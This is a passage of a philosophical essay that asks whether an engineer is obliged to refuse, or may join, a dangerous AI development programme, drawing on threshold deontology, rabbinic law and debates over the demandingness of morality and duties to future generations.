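This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that people may let others die for no reason. But pressing a button requires no sacrifice, so the reply does not show that people lose this latitude when helping would end their careers. Unruh's supporters could also amend the view to say that a person who won't press a button for a drowning stranger has not really made other people's good one of her aims. Hurka considers this answer on behalf of Kantians, who also think that the duty to help leaves people some latitude. He points out that, on this answer, whether we excuse a failure to help depends on how much the person would have lost by helping. The judge then needs to know how much loss excuses how much harm, and M was meant to settle this.

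Chappell would add that good people want to act well and do not stop at the minimum that duty requires. He may be right, and this may give the engineer a good reason to refuse. But his point is about whether refusing is the better choice, and the question here is whether it is a duty.

### Whether future people count for less

An M of 50 million is necessary only if 10¹⁶ possible people count as much as those alive today. Floris (2026) argues in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future* that they do not. He thinks people who will probably exist in the distant future already have moral status, and that we can wrong them now. We would wrong the people living two thousand years from now if we spent the money for fighting climate change on trivial luxuries, even if some generation in between fixed the problem. But he thinks their present status is lower than ours, because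 we are already persons and they are only expected to become persons.

Floris defends the ranking with the example of an opportunity to educate a poor community. The opportunity is valuable only because educating the community would be, so it is worth less than the education itself. Likewise, he thinks, being an expected person matters only because being a person does, and therefore matters less. The example may not fully support the ranking. An opportunity is worth less than the real thing partly because it may come to nothing, and multiplying lives by probabilities already accounts for that. If a future person is nearly certain to exist, it is not clear why she should count for less than the probability implies.

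If Floris is right, the interests of people alive now take priority over equally weighty interests of future people, but a grave interest of future people can still override a minor one of ours. He doesn't discuss prerogatives, but his view has different implications for the two engineers. The condemned engineer is defending her life, and no single future person has a weightier interest at stake. The other is defending a career, which matters less than a life, so the lower status of future people doesn't settle her case.

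It is also unclear whether Floris's future people have any claim to be born. He gives them rights to things like a sustainable environment and enough material resources, which are decent conditions for people who will live. A right to humanity's continued existence would go beyond these.

Even if they have such a claim, Floris does not say how much less it counts, and the amount matters here. To bring 50 million expected lives down to 100, the most that even a generous M could outweigh, each future person would have to count 1/500,000 as much as a person alive now. That would be a very steep discount for people whom, on Floris's own account, we can wrong today.

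## Decide whether a threshold turns permission into duty

With a multiplier, the engineer's permission to protect herself weakens gradually as more lives depend on her. Some people instead believe that her life and labour are her own, so she may keep them whether refusing would save forty people or four hundred. Yet many of them would hesitate if refusing were certain to save a continent. Threshold deontology, the view that constraints hold until the harm to be averted passes some very high level, might explain their hesitation. But its defenders developed it for prohibitions, such as the one on killing, and the judge needs to know whether it also applies to permissions.

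### Moore's dam

In *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), the legal theorist Larry Alexander summarizes a view he rejects. On this view, you may not torture or kill an innocent person to save two or three others, even though fewer people would die. But if you could save enough people, torture or killing becomes permissible, and perhaps even a duty. The legal philosopher Michael Moore defended the view in *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989), an article about an Israeli commission that had largely approved of the methods the country's security service used on terrorist suspects.

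Moore compares a constraint to a dam, as Cook (2017) explains in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*. Water can rise behind the dam without any effect until it reaches the top and spills over. Moore puts the top very high, and doubts that an interrogator would ever face a real decision in which enough lives were at stake to justify torturing an innocent person.

Other philosophers have raised similar possibilities. Robert Nozick, who treated rights as firm limits on what anyone may do, left open in 1974 whether they still hold in moral catastrophes. Thomas Nagel suggested that the ban on deliberately killing an innocent person gives way when nothing else would avert some enormous harm, such as fifty innocent deaths. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer argued that a community facing a "supreme emergency" may override the rights of innocent people. His example was Britain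 early in the Second World War, when bombing German cities seemed the only way to hold off a Nazi victory. He thought the justification lapsed once Britain had other ways to fight. He was writing about leaders acting for a whole community, and he doubted that private individuals have the same permission.

Absolutists reject thresholds. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", and someone who agrees with him will think the engineer must refuse, whatever the consequences, if her work would wrong the people it endangers.

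### Where the threshold lies

Alexander asks why the threshold for killing should be 2 lives, or 20, or 200, or 2,000. Anthony Ellis had already raised this question in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*. In his example, terrorists have hijacked a plane with 400 people on board and will blow it up unless you murder someone. Threshold deontologists think you may not murder to save one person, but Ellis supposes they would let you do it to save 400. If so, the murder must become right at some number in between.

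Ellis thinks nothing could justify setting the threshold at one point rather than another. On a deontological view, the wrongness of murder does not come from its consequences, so there is no common scale on which to weigh it against lives saved. He contrasts this with a driver who breaks the speed limit on an empty road to get someone with a heart attack to hospital. We can discuss how fast is too fast because the speed limit and the exception to it both exist to protect life.

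Some people reply that the boundary is vague, just as no exact number of hairs separates the bald from the hairy. Ellis answers that a vague boundary somewhere between 50 and 60 lives needs justification as much as an exact one at 57.

Cook replaces the single threshold with a range. In his illustration, murdering one person is wrong if it saves fewer than 50, permitted but not required if it saves between 50 and 100, and a duty if it saves more than 100. The range begins where most people's judgements become unsure and ends where they become confident again, so it may differ between cultures. Cook believes this answers the objection that thresholds are arbitrary, because the theory is meant to give structure to common moral beliefs.

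Ellis had rejected agreement as a solution. He argued that a person must be able to criticize the morality of her own group, and that if everyone settled on a threshold of 50 without being able to say why, he would find their agreement mysterious and learn nothing from it about right and wrong. Cook replies that people can revise their judgements after reflection. But it is hard to see why an average of other people's reactions should oblige the engineer to ruin her career, especially if she has thought about the matter more carefully than they have.

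Ellis's own solution is to think of moral requirements as we think of laws. A legislature has to choose an exact speed limit, and its choice of 70 over 69 is arbitrary, but the law's aim determines roughly where the limit should be. A judge can treat the threshold in the same way, saying that three lives are too few and a million are plenty without explaining why 100 are enough and 99 are not.

Deciding what the judge should count is harder. In the standard examples, the disaster will certainly happen unless someone breaks the constraint. The engineer fears the deaths of 8 billion people, which would pass any threshold, but her refusal has only one chance in 200 million of preventing them. If the size of the disaster were enough, the threshold would be passed for everyone with the slightest chance of affecting it, including the programme's typists. Cook quotes Nagel's remark that we should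 keep to absolute restrictions unless the considerations against them are "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain". By that standard the engineer's case is far below the threshold. If we relax that standard and count expected lives, the number to compare with the threshold is 40, slightly below Nagel's fifty.

### Just below the threshold

Alexander also thinks any exact threshold gives absurd results in cases near it. His examples, which Cook quotes, assume that police may torture an innocent person only if at least 100 lives are at stake.

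Suppose torture is permissible only if it saves at least 100 lives, and a terrorist has hidden 100 hostages, each with a bomb nearby. The police torture his innocent mother until he reveals where one hostage is. Now only 99 people are in danger, so it seems the police must stop. They have then tortured a woman to save one person, which the threshold theory forbids, and the other 99 hostages mattered only for reaching the threshold. Cook replies that the police should carry on, because the torture was justified by the 100 people the whole process would save. But he adds that if the terrorist gives up only 50 hostages and then stops talking, the torture was never permissible. The police could not have known this when they began, so his answer is little help in deciding what to do.

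In another example there are only 99 hostages. The police trick a man in a wheelchair into moving close to the bomb, which brings the number to 100, then torture the mother and save everyone. The man was already at some risk of injury, so the trick may even have made him safer. Cook says the police still acted wrongly because they used him as a means to make it permissible to use someone else. Saving 100 lives is only just enough to justify the torture, so it cannot justify the trick as well. A million lives might justify both.

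Thresholds for refusing dangerous work have a similar problem. Suppose an engineer must give up her career only if this would save at least fifty expected lives. A thousand engineers whose refusals would each save 40 could all accept their jobs, though together they could save 40,000. The programme could also keep every employee below the threshold by splitting the work among more people. To avoid this, the judge could apply the threshold to the work as a whole, as Cook does with the torture. But then the engineer might have to give up her career because of what a thousand people could achieve together, even if the other 999 did not intend to refuse.

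### Whether the view collapses into consequentialism

According to Alexander, threshold deontologists believe that innocent people become resources for others to use once the threshold is reached. He finds this change hard to believe. Saul Smilansky similarly argues that threshold deontologists are not really deontologists, since they sometimes follow constraints and sometimes follow consequences.

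Cook answers that breaking a constraint remains wrong in one respect even when it is right overall. Someone who tortures an innocent person to save a city has acted rightly, but should still apologize to the victim and try to make amends. On the simplest consequentialist view, nobody has been wronged, so it is harder to see why an apology would be due.

Alexander and Moore set out a more technical version of the worry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deontological ethics. Thresholds can vary with the seriousness of the wrong, so that it takes less to justify treading on a snail than treading on a baby. But a theory with sliding thresholds may always yield the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism that gives extra weight to what the agent does herself.

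What happens past the threshold matters more to the judge. Alexander and Moore note that it is unclear whether every life then counts equally or whether people can still give some lives more weight. Suppose the engineer may put herself first until 50 lives are at stake, and after that every life counts equally. She could then let 49 people die to keep her job, but to save 51 she would have to give up her own life if necessary. More plausibly, the larger her loss, the more lives it takes to outweigh it, but then the threshold for her permission is the same thing as the multiplier M.

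### From prohibitions to permissions

In their entry, Alexander and Moore observe that philosophers have mostly discussed thresholds for constraints, but that it is equally plausible that prerogatives give way when the consequences are awful enough. In *In Defense of Stakes Sensitivity*, Chappell takes it to be obvious that they do. He points out that moderate deontologists already let very high stakes override the most serious constraints, and he thinks prerogatives must be sensitive to stakes too.

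Suppose you could certainly save a million people either by killing an innocent stranger or by giving up your career. If the stakes are high enough to permit the killing, it would be outrageous to kill the stranger and keep the career. It also seems strange to say that you may kill the stranger to save the million, but may keep your job even if the million die.

Hurka's suggestion that constraints and permissions can be weighed against each other makes the argument more exact. Suppose that the prohibition on killing one innocent person is as strong as a duty to save 50 lives, and that your permission to protect your own life is as strong as a duty to save 400. The permission is then stronger than the prohibition, so you may kill an innocent person to save yourself, which hardly anyone accepts. Anyone who thinks that saving 50 lives can justify a killing must therefore hold that your permission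 to protect your own life is weaker than a duty to save 50, which means that you must also die if that would save 50 people. In general, stakes high enough to permit a killing are high enough to make self-sacrifice a duty.

This limits how much weight the two engineers may give their own losses. Refusing would save 40 expected lives in either case.

| Lives that justify killing one innocent person | Upper limit on M | Engineer who would be executed for refusing | Engineer who would lose a career worth a tenth of a life |
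|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | May join if M is above 40 | Must refuse |
| 100 | 100 | May join if M is above 40 | Must refuse |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | May join if M is above 40 | May join if M is above 400 |

The higher the threshold for killing, the weaker the argument that the engineer has a duty to refuse. Someone who follows Moore in setting it very high could consistently allow her to protect her career. But if the judge counts 10¹⁶ future people, the expected number of lives saved rises to 50 million, and it is very hard to think of a threshold for killing that would still leave her free to join.

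The calculation works only if permissions and prohibitions belong on the same scale. Philosophers who agree with Judith Jarvis Thomson think your own losses count for nothing against a duty not to kill, so they can say you may not kill to save yourself, however strong your permission is in other cases. They could set M at 400 and the threshold for killing at 50 without contradiction. But they would still have to defend the person who kills the stranger and keeps the career.

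### Being allowed and being obliged

One reason to doubt the parity argument is that lifting a prohibition normally only permits an act. In Alexander's account of Moore's view, torture past the threshold is permitted and only "perhaps" required. Most deontologists also think that a bystander may, but need not, divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. If they are right, the fact that someone may harm others to prevent a disaster doesn't show that she must bear a loss to prevent it.

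Frowe argues in *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming* that the bystander ordinarily must divert the trolley. She treats diverting it as a rescue, and she holds that a person who can rescue others without violating anyone's rights has a duty to do so unless the rescuer would have to sacrifice too much.

Frowe's critics think that reasons to save lives and reasons not to kill are too different to balance exactly. Someone torn between a career in law and one in philosophy would not be swayed by a slightly higher salary from the law firm, though the same difference would easily decide between two similar law firms. Likewise, a bystander who is permitted but not required to kill one person to save five does not become required to do so because a sixth person is on the track. To use illustrative numbers, diverting the trolley might be optional when it saves between three and 15 people, and pushing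 someone in front of it might be optional when it saves between 100 and 500.

These ranges are wide but have upper limits, so above some number the bystander has to act. On this reply, then, great stakes can create duties, and the judge must still find out whether the engineer is within the optional range.

A more fundamental reply is that the two thresholds have opposite effects, since a person gains an option when a prohibition stops applying and loses one when a permission does. Someone could consistently believe that emergencies free us from some ordinary rules without believing that they give other people a claim on our lives. Thomas Hobbes took a similar view of punishment. He thought that a ruler might justly condemn a man to death, but that the man was still free to resist.

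People who base prerogatives on rights may struggle to use this reply. According to Muñoz, you may keep your spare kidney because of the same right that stops others from taking it. If an emergency were grave enough to let others take the kidney, it would have overridden that right, and it is not clear what would still entitle you to withhold the kidney. A defender of the permission could answer, following Hobbes, that nobody can reasonably expect a person to cooperate in her own death. I might be wrong to stop you from taking something without being obliged to hand it over, but that is much more convincing when the thing is my life than when it is my job.

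The case for a threshold on permissions is strong when refusing would end someone's career, at least for people who believe in thresholds for killing. They can reasonably disagree when the refuser would die.

### Dying for the whole people

Jewish legal scholars have long argued about whether someone can be required to die to save a larger number of people. The Tosefta, an early collection of rabbinic law, discusses attackers who threaten to kill a group of Jews unless the group hands over one member to be killed. The group must let everyone be killed rather than choose a victim. If the attackers name the person they want, the group may hand him over, though the rabbis disagreed about whether he must also have committed a capital crime.

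These rulings concern giving up someone else, but in the early twentieth century Rabbis Abraham Isaac Kook and Shlomo Zalman Pines corresponded about giving up one's own life. Kook thought a person may sacrifice himself to save many others but does not have to. Pines thought it was forbidden, since Jewish law puts preserving one's own life above nearly all other commandments. But they agreed that a person must die if it would save the entire Jewish people.

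Kook based this duty on a court's power to depart from the ordinary law in an emergency, whereas Pines thought the ordinary law already required it. Neither argued that the duty arises once the number of people saved passes a threshold. Both treated saving a people as different in kind from saving many individuals. Someone who shares this view might, for the same reason, treat human extinction, which would destroy every people at once, as much worse than the deaths of several billion people that left survivors.

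In another case, Kook thought that numbers might matter. A man will be killed unless he lets himself be thrown onto an infant, who will be crushed. Medieval commentators held that he need not die to prevent this, because he would not be acting. Kook suggested that he might have to die if there were several infants, but said that the question needed more study. Kook also thought that someone who would soon die anyway must give up his remaining time to save another person. That would apply to an engineer who was sure that the system would kill her along with everyone else and that refusing would stop it.

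Kook and Pines were considering someone whose death would save the people, but the engineer's death would have one chance in 200 million of doing so. Kook's reasoning also relies on an authority that can declare an emergency, and in her case the nearest thing to one is the government that wants to recruit her. Modern rabbis have used his reasoning to support military service. *The Commandment to Serve in the Army* cites it for the view that the laws for the public differ from those for individuals, so individuals must accept danger in war for the public's sake. Her government could use the same argument to tell her she must join.

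### The same stakes as a reason to join

Thomas Hill observes in *Moral Purity and the Lesser Evil* that in a world of fully conscientious people, nobody would have to decide whether to do a lesser evil to stop someone else from doing a greater one. George faced a choice like this at the weapons laboratory, and so does an engineer who believes that a more reckless person will build the system if she doesn't.

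If no constraint forbids the work, her argument for joining does not depend on a threshold. The duty to help requires her to do whatever makes people safer, and if joining does that, she has no duty to refuse. A threshold matters only if the work would wrong the people it endangers. She would then have to show that the danger she could prevent is great enough to override the constraint.

If her replacement would add a fifth more danger than she would, joining prevents 160 expected deaths on balance, though her own work accounts for 800. If a constraint can be overridden only when fifty lives are saved for each one taken, joining would have to prevent 40,000. Her replacement's work would then need to be 51 times as dangerous as hers, and it seems very unlikely that a government would hire someone that dangerous.

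But this test may be too strict, because the people she would endanger are the same people she would protect. The man on the trolley's side track was safe until the bystander diverted it, whereas everyone at risk from the AI system is slightly safer if the careful engineer takes the job. Rabbi Efrayim haKohen of Vilna reasoned similarly about the man whom the attackers had named. He thought the group could hand him over because he would have died with the others anyway, not because this would save many people. If that is right, preventing far fewer than 40,000 deaths might be enough to justify joining, provided joining clearly does prevent them.

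The engineer's case for joining would not be clear if the programme could use both candidates. If it hires her and then gives the reckless applicant the next vacancy, she has added her work to his and increased the danger. She must also have no better way of reducing it. If she could help a regulator write rules for the programme, or warn the public about it, she cannot say that joining is the only way to prevent the harm. Walzer's example suggests that the justification can also lapse. If she joined because nobody else could restrain the programme, that may not be a reason to stay once an inspector can.

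The developers' part in creating the emergency also matters. The police in Alexander's example put a man in danger and then used that danger to justify torture. Similarly, a government might speed up a race to build AI and then argue that the race is so dangerous that careful people must join. The engineer did not start the race, so the argument may still give her a reason to join. But the government cannot excuse itself by pointing to a danger it created, and she should ask whether joining would help it create another.

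If all these conditions hold, the engineer may join, but it is a further question whether she must. People who use the parity argument to demand refusal cannot easily avoid that question. If high enough stakes can take away her permission to protect her career, they can presumably also take away her permission to stay out of work she hates. Proponents of the argument would then have to say that a pacifist could be obliged to build weapons to keep a worse person from building them, which many will find harder to accept than a duty to resign.

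There is some reason to treat a duty to refuse differently from a duty to join. A person who refuses remains free to do almost anything else, but a person who joins gives the programme years of her work, and her right to choose that work is part of what a prerogative protects. A duty to join would therefore require higher stakes than a duty to refuse, and better evidence than a recruiter's assurance that the other candidate is worse. The engineer might begin by asking for the power to halt a dangerous test. If the programme won't give her that, it is hard to see how her caution would save anyone.

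## Check whether the demand ever stops

Suppose the engineer turns the job down and loses her career. A year later, a journalist asks her to describe the programme in public, which could send her to prison. If she had to refuse the job because so many lives were at stake, she apparently has to speak out too, since they still are. The same reasoning would demand another sacrifice after prison.

The worry extends well beyond her. It follows from three claims that many people would accept one at a time:

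- When enough is at stake, a costly act can become a duty.
- Almost anyone, at almost any time, can do something that slightly reduces the risk of human extinction. A nurse could retrain as a safety researcher, and a pensioner could write to her representative.
- Extinction would be so terrible that even a slight reduction in its probability does a great deal of good.

Together they suggest that everyone has this duty, that it covers every career choice and every free evening, and that nobody ever finishes it. A judge who tells the engineer that she must refuse needs to know whether the same reasoning leads to this endless duty.

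How much the duty demands depends heavily on whether future people count. Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary person could cut the probability of extinction by one in 100 billion by spending an 80,000-hour career on the problem. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the career saves 0.08 lives in expectation, or a millionth of a life per hour. That is about 20 minutes for someone with forty years left, and hardly anyone thinks we must give up an hour so that a stranger can have 20 minutes. But if 10¹⁶ future people count as well, each hour saves more than one life in expectation, so a two-hour trip to the cinema looks as bad as letting two people drown.

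If the judge counts only people alive today, the nurse and the pensioner are unlikely to face endless demands. The engineer is more likely to, because her refusal counts as saving 40 lives, 500 times what the ordinary career would achieve. If she has other ways of reducing the danger by that much, the demands on her could go on for years.

### From the pond to the far future

The modern argument for such a demand began with Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), written while millions of refugees in East Bengal were short of food. Singer argued that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Someone who passes a shallow pond where a child is drowning ought to wade in, though it will ruin his clothes. Singer thought it makes no moral difference whether the child is ten yards away or ten thousand miles away, or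 whether other people could help instead.

If that is right, we have a duty to give to famine relief instead of buying clothes we don't need, and then a duty to give again. Neither gift is generous or supererogatory. Singer accepted that, as the world was, people ought to be "working full time" to relieve great suffering, though he allowed that exhausted people achieve less. He took this conclusion as a criticism of how we live and saw no reason to take it as a criticism of his argument.

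He also offered a weaker principle, which requires us to prevent very bad things only when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. A career is morally significant, so this principle alone would let the engineer keep hers, whatever the danger. But it would still require her to give up one evening, then another, until she had lost as much as if she had given up her career.

Shelly Kagan went further. His *Précis of The limits of morality* (1991) describes his 1989 book as an attack on two common beliefs, that there are limits to the sacrifices we must make for others and that some acts are wrong even when they would do the most good. He had already complained that philosophers assume the first belief without defending it, and *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* shows that the defences they do offer tend to excuse too much.

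One of his targets was David Heyd, who had suggested that reasons to help others and reasons to pursue our own lives cannot be compared in strength. If so, nobody could say that the man at the pond must save the child, because his reason to save her would not be stronger than his reason to keep his clothes dry. Heyd also suggested that moral duties cover only what people need in order to live together, but society would survive even if nobody ever rescued a stranger. If either argument excuses the engineer from refusing, it also excuses the man at the pond from saving the child.

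Kagan has a good reply to another popular objection, that it would be unjust to conscript people into a lifetime of good works. Even if it would be, that shows only that other people may not force the sacrifice on them. The engineer might be wrong to keep her career, and it might also be wrong for anyone to force her out of it.

Singer's famine did at least have an end. The refugees needed an estimated £464 million to survive for a year, and once donors had raised it, nobody would have had to give more for that purpose. The far future has no such figure. Mogensen uses a simple model from economics, where people have argued for about a century over how much each generation should save for its successors. Everyone in a generation is equally rich, and every generation is the same size. If savings earn a return of r, humanity has a chance δ of dying out in each period, and η measures how quickly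 extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, the share of output that each generation ought to save is roughly:

saving rate = (r − δ) ÷ (η × r)

With r at 4 per cent, δ at 0.1 per cent and η at 1, people should save about 97 per cent of what they produce. Raising η to 2 halves that figure. But η also expresses how much we dislike inequality, so raising it increases what the rich owe the poor today.

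Denying that we owe it to possible people to create them does not end the demand either. Mogensen points out that infantile Tay-Sachs disease, which kills children after great suffering, affects about one newborn in 320,000 in the United States. At that rate it would strike around 30 billion of the next 10¹⁶ people. Someone who cares only about preventing miserable lives would therefore also have an endless task. That task might not include preventing extinction because, as Southan notes, a longer future would contain more such lives.

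Floris's view would partly limit the demand. He thinks future people have a lower status at present than we do, so our effect on the far future can't be the most important feature of what we do today, though the far future is still one of our main priorities. People can usually combine a main priority with a job and a family, but Floris doesn't say how much time this one should take.

### Fair shares

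One natural limit is to do one's share and no more. Singer considered an early version of this limit, in which he needn't give more than £5 because the refugees would have enough if everyone in his circumstances gave that much. He replied that this would follow only if the others actually gave £5, and they were not going to.

Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, developed the idea much further. He thinks the trouble with utilitarianism is unfairness, and that complaints about the size of its demands mostly defend the status quo. Under utilitarianism, a person who does her duty has to do more whenever others neglect theirs. Murphy therefore proposed a compliance condition, under which the demands on a person when others fall short "should not exceed what they would be" if everyone complied (quoted in *Give Till It Hurts?*).

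Murphy's condition would help the engineer a great deal. If all the programme's engineers ought to refuse, and did, the programme would close. The government could hardly prosecute a thousand people, and good programmers would soon find other work. She would lose little, so on Murphy's view the duty to help could not require her to lose much more just because her colleagues had not refused. But the condition limits only the duty to help. If her work would wrong the people it endangers, she can't excuse it on the grounds that her colleagues are wronging them too.

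The obvious objection is that her colleagues' failure harms other people too. *Fair shares and others' responsibilities* (2008) argues that people in desperate need shouldn't have to bear the burden of others' failings either, and that they would suffer far more from it than we would. If two children are drowning and the only other passer-by walks off after I have pulled out the first, I have done my share, but I clearly can't leave the second. I seem to have a fair complaint against the man who walked off, but the unfairness to me seems a poor reason to let the child drown.

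Mogensen raises a different objection, that full compliance includes compliance by people not yet born. If every later generation saves as it should, our savings earn returns indefinitely, which produces the figure of 97 per cent, whereas there is little point in saving much if a later generation will consume it all. Similarly, in Thorstad's model, cutting this century's extinction risk is worth far more if later centuries are safe. Murphy's condition therefore sets the limit by assuming the circumstances in which the demand is heaviest, so a fair share of looking after the far future could be nearly everything one has.

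Murphy's condition applies only to what people do from now on. It protects me from taking over a responsibility that you could still carry out yourself, and the dead can no longer carry out theirs. So although we would be much richer if earlier generations had all saved as they should, the condition doesn't excuse us from making ourselves poorer than we would then have been. In the same way, if the engineer's predecessors have already built half the system, she has to start from the danger as it stands.

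Despite these objections, the argument from fair shares still has some force among people alive now. Someone who sets the far future aside may reasonably feel that the colleagues who joined have let the engineer down, and that this counts against asking her for yet another sacrifice. But it doesn't seem enough to settle the matter when lives depend on her.

### Counting what she has already given

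The multiplier M does surprisingly little to limit the total sacrifice required of us, as Cullity (2009) explains in *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition*. Under any reasonable M, we must still save a life when doing so takes almost no sacrifice. If enough people were in danger, we could meet that requirement again and again until we had nothing left, even though no single demand was too heavy.

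Cullity calls this way of counting iterative, because it starts afresh each time. The alternative, which he calls aggregative, adds up all the losses from helping. Suppose that M is 10 and the engineer lost a tenth of a life by refusing. Somebody now asks her to lead a campaign that would take another tenth and save 1.5 expected lives. Taken alone, the campaign is a duty, because her loss counts as one life. Including her earlier loss brings the total to two lives, so she may decline.

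To get this result, the judge has to count her past losses but ignore the 40 lives she saved by bearing them, which a critic may call inconsistent. The demand also takes longer to stop when the stakes are high. If the campaign would save 40 lives, she must lead it, and if opportunities on that scale kept coming, she would have to take them until she had nothing left to give, because even her whole life counts as only ten lives.

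Cullity's main argument gives a reason for counting in this lopsided way. It starts from a limit on when one person's interests can create a duty for another. If you are cold, you have an interest in having a warm coat. But if the coat belongs to someone else and it would be wrong for you to have it, your interest can't oblige me to get it for you. So your interest in having something can oblige me to help you get it only if it wouldn't be wrong for you to have it.

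He then argues that your interest in staying alive can oblige me to help you, and so can many smaller interests. If I could reunite you with a dear friend by passing on a message and don't bother, I treat you badly. Friendships, projects and achievements are also much of why it is good for you to go on living. If your interest in them can oblige me to help you, it can't be wrong for you to pursue them, so it can't be wrong for me either. Someone who starts from the duty to save lives therefore can't conclude that everybody must give up everything that makes a life worth saving.

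On this argument, a person may decline once her total losses are substantial, which Cullity explains as big enough that other people could have a duty to help her avoid them. Past losses matter and past good works don't, because the limit protects her chance of a worthwhile life, and what she has already lost affects how much of that chance remains.

Cullity's argument is ingenious, but it may not apply in an emergency. On an ordinary day I ought to pass on your friend's message about meeting her, even though it would be wrong for you to go while your neighbour's house was on fire and you could put it out. My duty assumes only that meeting friends is normally all right. The engineer's critics could say that she, too, will be free to pursue a career when the danger is over. The argument is much stronger against a demand that never ends. If nobody may ever turn to the things that make life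 good, it is hard to say what the engineer would be saving people for. Cullity says only that our usual judgements about helping assume limits on what can be demanded of us, and he allows that there might be another argument against those judgements.

One great sacrifice can excuse the engineer from further heavy losses, perhaps for the rest of her life, but not from small losses that would save someone in front of her. If she passes Singer's pond the week after losing her career, she still has to wade in to save the drowning child.

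### Emergencies that end

Some defenders of utilitarianism attribute its demands to the state of the world. Elizabeth Ashford argues that morality is so demanding because we live in a constant emergency, in which some people are always in desperate need and richer people can always help them. Peter Railton similarly says that consequentialism would disrupt our lives much less if wealth were more equal and governments less repressive. The engineer might find this encouraging, since it suggests that any great sacrifices she has to make now would be temporary.

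Mogensen thinks this hope fails once we count the far future. In his savings model, nobody is poor and nothing has gone wrong, yet people must save 97 per cent of their output because savings grow. Similarly, a peaceful and just world with a splendid future ahead might still be able to make that future longer or better, so the demand on its citizens would never stop. If those circumstances are normal, the theory normally makes extreme demands.

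Someone who counts only people alive today can still accept Ashford's answer. The danger AI poses to those people might end if researchers found a reliable way to control the most powerful systems, or if governments agreed not to build such systems. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the danger covered a single decade. That is a long time to live as if at war, but people have lived through wars that long.

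How hard they should work during those years is a separate question. A familiar answer is that even someone who cares only about extinction should rest and see her friends, because tired and lonely people are useless. *The tyranny of existential risk* (2024), a blog post that tests ten escapes from the demand, finds two faults with this answer. First, the nearer the catastrophe, the less time there is for the benefits of rest to make up for the lost work. Second, it is bleak to think of friends as a means of keeping up one's output. The second fault seems worse to me, but it shows only that we need a better reason for seeing our friends.

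### Why refusing is easier to finish than helping

Singer's donor can always give more, but the engineer can refuse to work on every dangerous system in the world without using any of her time. Refusing is a single act, and although she may lose her career or spend some years in prison, the loss has a definite size. If the government approaches her again next year, she will have less to lose because her clearance will already be gone.

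If her duty to refuse comes from a constraint against endangering people, the demand on her stops once she has left the programme, because she then keeps the duty completely without doing anything more. The judge can therefore tell her that she must refuse without requiring anything of her afterwards.

If the duty is only a duty to help, the difference mostly disappears, because the 40 lives were what made refusing a duty. Suppose that exposing the programme would save 400 expected lives and put her in prison for twenty of her remaining forty years. Her loss counts as five lives with an M of 10 and 50 with an M of 100, so she must speak in either case. The forecaster is in the same position. If he must resign because the scandal would delay the programme, he must presumably also give interviews about it for as long as anyone listens.

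The judge can slow this down by assessing the later acts as carefully as the refusal. Exposure might delay the programme, but it might also show a rival government how to build the same system, in which case the expected saving could be small or negative. *The tyranny of existential risk* warns against relying too heavily on such doubts, because we can usually tell whether an act is likely to help. That seems right for the forecaster's interviews but less clear for publishing technical secrets.

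Cullity's account of cooperation also distinguishes refusing from campaigning. He suggests that a person must join a shared effort when its aim is important, contributions of that type are essential to it, and her own reasons for staying out are weak. People must pay their fares, because public transport depends on them, but they needn't miss a concert they have looked forward to all year for a rally that will probably change nothing. Engineers' refusals are essential to stopping a programme that cannot run without engineers, whereas no campaign depends on one more marcher. But an engineer has strong reasons of her own not to join a refusal, so the account explains why she has more reason to refuse than to march without showing that she must do either.

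The blog post also raises the nastier possibility that the demand might require people to do terrible things for a tiny reduction in risk, as well as to give things up. Moral constraints rule this out for almost everyone. Someone who hurts people in the hope of slowing an AI programme has nothing like the certainty that Nagel thought necessary to override such a constraint.

### Doubts about the complaint itself

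In *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*, Sobel argues that it begs the question to reject a moral theory for demanding too much. In his example, Joe has two healthy kidneys, and Sally will die unless she gets one. People say that a theory is too demanding if it requires Joe to give up a kidney. Yet a theory that lets him keep it leaves Sally to die, which is a much bigger loss, and nobody calls that theory too demanding on her. So people who make the objection can't care only about the size of a loss. They must already think it worse to require a loss than to permit one.

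Sobel gives the same answer to complaints that morality demands a lifetime of sacrifices or never allows a day off. If someone wants morality to demand a little less at weekends, Sobel replies that the people who go without help are just as badly off then.

Mogensen argues that Sobel's comparison fails for most future people, because someone who never exists has not suffered a loss. He adds that a person who turns from helping the poor to helping the far future leaves today's poor to bear the burden. People alive now would lose their lives in a catastrophe, but each of them loses only a tiny chance of survival when the engineer declines to help. Sobel notes that his comparison assumes a particular person who would lose at least as much as the helper. He says a defender who relies on cases without such a person needs a separate argument against adding up small benefits. The judge who has decided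 to add them up therefore can't rely on such cases.

Given Sobel's charge, the judge needs a further reason for saying "She has done enough," such as the claim that her life is her own or Cullity's point about what makes lives worth saving.

Berkey (2016), in *The demandingness of morality*, is suspicious of the feeling that she has done enough. A moderate principle, one that lets people give their own interests extra weight, may still require enormous sacrifices in a world with enough suffering, just as a modest tax rate can produce a huge bill. He thinks philosophers who expect the demands to be moderate too are relying on intuitions that we have strong reasons to distrust. His dissertation, *Against Moderate Morality*, also rejects the excuse that one well-off person's sacrifice is too small to matter.

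His target is the comfort of typical well-off people, whose feelings about what they owe might understandably be unreliable. The engineer's case is different, since many people who have nothing to gain from excusing her would hesitate to send her to prison. Still, his distinction applies to her, because even a moderate principle may require a great deal of the few people who can affect a catastrophe.

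Critics could also object that a moral theory should not ask too much even in situations that may never arise. York (2024), in *Moral Demandingness and Modal Demandingness*, argues that a true moral theory would be true in any circumstances, so critics who think a theory demands too much have to consider what it would demand in all of them. Ordinary morality then looks demanding as well. Parents must look after their children, and this was a terrible burden during the European famine of 1315 to 1317. Nobody can work out how often, across all possible situations, ordinary morality would ask too much, so its defenders can't be sure that their objection to consequentialism doesn't also apply to ordinary morality.

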